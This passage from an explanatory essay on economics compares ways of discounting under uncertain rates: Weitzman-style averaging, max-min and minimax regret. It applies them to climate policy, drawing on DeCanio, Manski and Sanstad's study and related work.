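|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.990 | $0.935 | $0.962 | 3.9% |
| 10 | $0.905 | $0.508 | $0.707 | 3.5% |
| 50 | $0.608 | $0.034 | $0.321 | 2.3% |
| 100 | $0.370 | $0.001 | $0.185 | 1.7% |
| 200 | $0.137 | $0.000001 | $0.068 | 1.35% |

At 7 per cent, a dollar in a hundred years is worth a tenth of a cent, so nearly all of the average comes from the 1 per cent rate. The further ahead the planner looks, the closer the effective rate gets to 1 per cent. If she averaged the rates instead and used 4 per cent, a dollar in a hundred years would be worth about 2 cents rather than 18.5.

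Weitzman fitted a gamma distribution to the economists' answers, which makes the discount rate for each further year a/(b + t), where t is the number of years from now and a and b are constants. With the mean and standard deviation above, that rate falls from about 4 per cent today to 1.9 per cent after 50 years and 1.2 per cent after 100. *The Weitzman Premium on the Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) confirms that discounting this way raises the estimated damage from a tonne of emissions. It also notes that the spread of rates could reflect differences in taste instead of uncertainty, so the weights can again be read in two ways.

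A planner who averages this way can look present-biased. With even weights on 1 and 7 per cent, she prefers $100 today to $130 in ten years, because the later payment is worth only $92 to her now. But she prefers $130 in 110 years to $100 in 100 years, because their present values are about $21.80 and $18.50. If she goes back to even weights when the hundredth year arrives, she will change her mind and prefer the $100. She can avoid this by continuing to value everything from the original date. *Why wait?* (2026) observes that some explanations of hyperbolic discounting in biology and psychology rely on the same averaging, applied to an unknown risk of losing a delayed reward. Some behaviour that looks like present bias may therefore be a sensible response to not knowing that risk.

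Averaging also requires comparable units. The table assumes that a dollar today is worth the same at both rates. If the planner instead assumes that a permanent income of a dollar a year is worth the same at both, as in the formula for max-min, the 7 per cent rate gets more weight. A dollar in a hundred years is then worth about 5 cents, and the effective rate is 3 per cent instead of 1.7. Both effective rates eventually approach 1 per cent, but the difference may still matter after a century.

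The planner also needs weights for the possible discount rates. Cropper, Arrow and colleagues (2014) state in *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?* that the argument for a declining rate applies if the analyst can assign probabilities to future rates and those rates are positively correlated.

### The worst rate depends on the project

Max-min needs no weights, but the discount rate it uses can depend on the starting point. Suppose a power company can spend an extra $1 million on a clean plant and so avoid $10 million of damage in a hundred years. If the dirty plant is the starting point, switching to the clean one costs money now and prevents damage later, so the least favourable discount rate is 7 per cent. The avoided damage is then worth only about $11,500 today, and a max-min planner keeps the dirty plant. If the clean plant is the starting point, switching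 to the dirty one saves $1 million now but causes the damage later, so the least favourable rate is 1 per cent. The damage is then worth $3.7 million today, and the planner keeps the clean plant.

Setting every measure to zero at the status quo always protects it in this way. The factor 1 − δ makes no difference here, because it never changes whether a project gains or loses at a given rate. An averaging planner who values a dollar today equally at both rates values the avoided damage at $1.85 million, so she builds the clean plant from either starting point. With the other choice of units, she values the avoided damage at about $0.5 million and builds the dirty plant.

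Caution can make a planner less patient. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) models a planner who decides when a company should pay dividends to members with different discount rates. The more she dislikes ambiguity, the more weight she gives to high rates, because dividends are benefits and the worst case is that delayed ones are worth little. As a result, the company behaves more impatiently.

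The axioms of Chambers and Echenique provide a different reason for max-min. One of them is that smoother streams are better, which plays the same role as Gilboa and Schmeidler's preference for hedging. If each year stands for a generation, a smoother stream is also fairer, and Mapping Ignorance's *How to choose a discount rate for long term public policies* describes the choice between averaging and max-min as one between degrees of fairness. Fairness between generations is a better reason than the usual argument from ignorance in one respect, because the generations at different dates really exist and can have claims against each other. But a planner who wants to protect the worst-off generation could do so directly, without taking the worst case over experts' discount rates.

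The planner could also soften the max-min rule. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) attaches a penalty to each expert's discount rate, which is larger the less she trusts that expert, as variational preferences do for weightings. Max-min is the special case in which she trusts some experts fully and ignores the rest.

### Minimax regret and climate policy

Minimax regret depends only on how far each policy falls short of the best one, so the starting point doesn't affect it. DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, apply it to a planner who knows neither the right discount rate nor the right climate model. They consider the seven whole-number rates from 1 to 7 per cent and six climate models, which predict between 1.57 and 2.44°C of warming per trillion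 tonnes of carbon. They work out the cheapest path of emission cuts for each of the 42 combinations, counting both the cost of the cuts and the damage from warming. Adding a policy of no cuts gives 43 policies to compare.

The losses in this model depend heavily on the discount rate. With one of the climate models, doing nothing costs 0.79 per cent of the present value of future world output at a discount rate of 5 per cent, and 42 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent. The best policy would reduce these losses to 0.51 and 3.5 per cent.

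The next table gives the largest regret, as a percentage of the same present value, for policies designed around the climate model from the Institut Pierre Simon Laplace. It uses middle estimates for the costs of cutting emissions and of warming.

| Rate the policy is designed for | Largest regret |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.51 |
| 2% | 0.27 |
| 3% | 0.92 |
| 5% | 2.85 |
| 7% | 5.13 |
| No cuts at all | 44.2 |

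The 2 per cent policy has the smallest maximum regret of the 43 policies. Its regret is highest, at 0.273, when the right rate is 1 per cent and the climate is very sensitive, because it then cuts emissions too little. Its regret is almost as high, at 0.270, when the right rate is 4 per cent and the climate is not very sensitive, because it then cuts too much. Policies based on higher rates do worse because cutting far too little causes much more regret than cutting somewhat too much.

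DeCanio and colleagues repeated the exercise with nine combinations of cost and damage estimates, and a policy designed for a 2 per cent discount rate came out best every time. In seven of the nine, peak warming stayed below 2°C even with the most sensitive climate model. In the other two, where cutting emissions was most expensive, it reached 2.2°C and 2.7°C.

Max-min would give two very different answers to the same problem. If the planner looks at total costs in present dollars, every policy costs most at a 1 per cent discount rate with the most sensitive climate model, so she optimises for that combination. If she looks at gains over doing nothing, the regrets that DeCanio and colleagues report imply that she should optimise for 7 per cent and the least sensitive model. The best policy for that combination gains only 0.02 per cent under it and more in every other case, and no policy can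 guarantee a larger gain. This is a strong reason to prefer minimax regret when nobody can say what baseline to measure from. Manski (2026), in *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*, gives the simpler reason that max-min is extremely conservative.

DeCanio and colleagues also hope that people with incompatible values could agree on the rule, because it limits how bad the policy looks to any of them. Someone who thinks a discount rate of 1 per cent is indefensible may be less willing to agree, because that rate helps determine the result no matter how few people favour it.

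The figure of 2 per cent matches the median risk-free rate recommended in a survey of over 200 experts, reported in *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, 2018). More than three quarters of the experts found that rate acceptable. The agreement is encouraging but proves little, because DeCanio and colleagues' result depends on 1 per cent being the lowest rate allowed. They left out zero because their model has no solution at that rate. The result also depends on measuring regret as a share of the present value of world output, which changes with the discount rate. Measuring regret in today's dollars could lead to a different choice of policy. Their model also assumes high baseline emissions and, in the next century, removal of carbon from the air on a scale that nobody has yet achieved. Manski adds that measuring welfare by world output ignores how income is distributed among people alive at the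 same time.

Other studies support low rates for the distant future more than they support 2 per cent specifically. Iverson (2013), in *Minimax regret discounting*, shows that a planner who minimises her largest regret acts as if her discount rate declined over time to the lowest one she considers possible. Weitzman reached the same conclusion using probabilities, which minimax regret does not need. When the candidates are Stern's and Nordhaus's rates, the effective rate reaches Stern's in just under 200 years. But according to *A quantitative minimax regret approach to climate change* (2010), the discount rate can still be vital if the analyst fixes it in advance and applies minimax regret only to the other unknowns. In that study, minimax regret led to much stricter targets than ordinary cost–benefit analysis only when the rate was fairly low and both climate sensitivity and damage might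 be high.

In the largest recent study, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) concentrate on those other unknowns. They combined published assumptions about growth, climate, costs and damage into 100 models and found the best policy for each. Of these policies, the one that minimises the largest regret across the models ends net emissions by 2050. A policy that maximises average welfare, weighting the 100 models equally, does so nearly thirty years later.

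Worrying about the worst case does not explain the whole thirty-year difference. Among the same 100 policies, the one with the lowest *average* regret also ends net emissions in 2050. With equal weights, minimising average regret is the same as maximising average welfare, provided both use the same units and the same list of policies. Rennels and colleagues optimised the averaging policy separately instead of choosing it from the 100, so at least part of the difference must come from the list of policies or the units.
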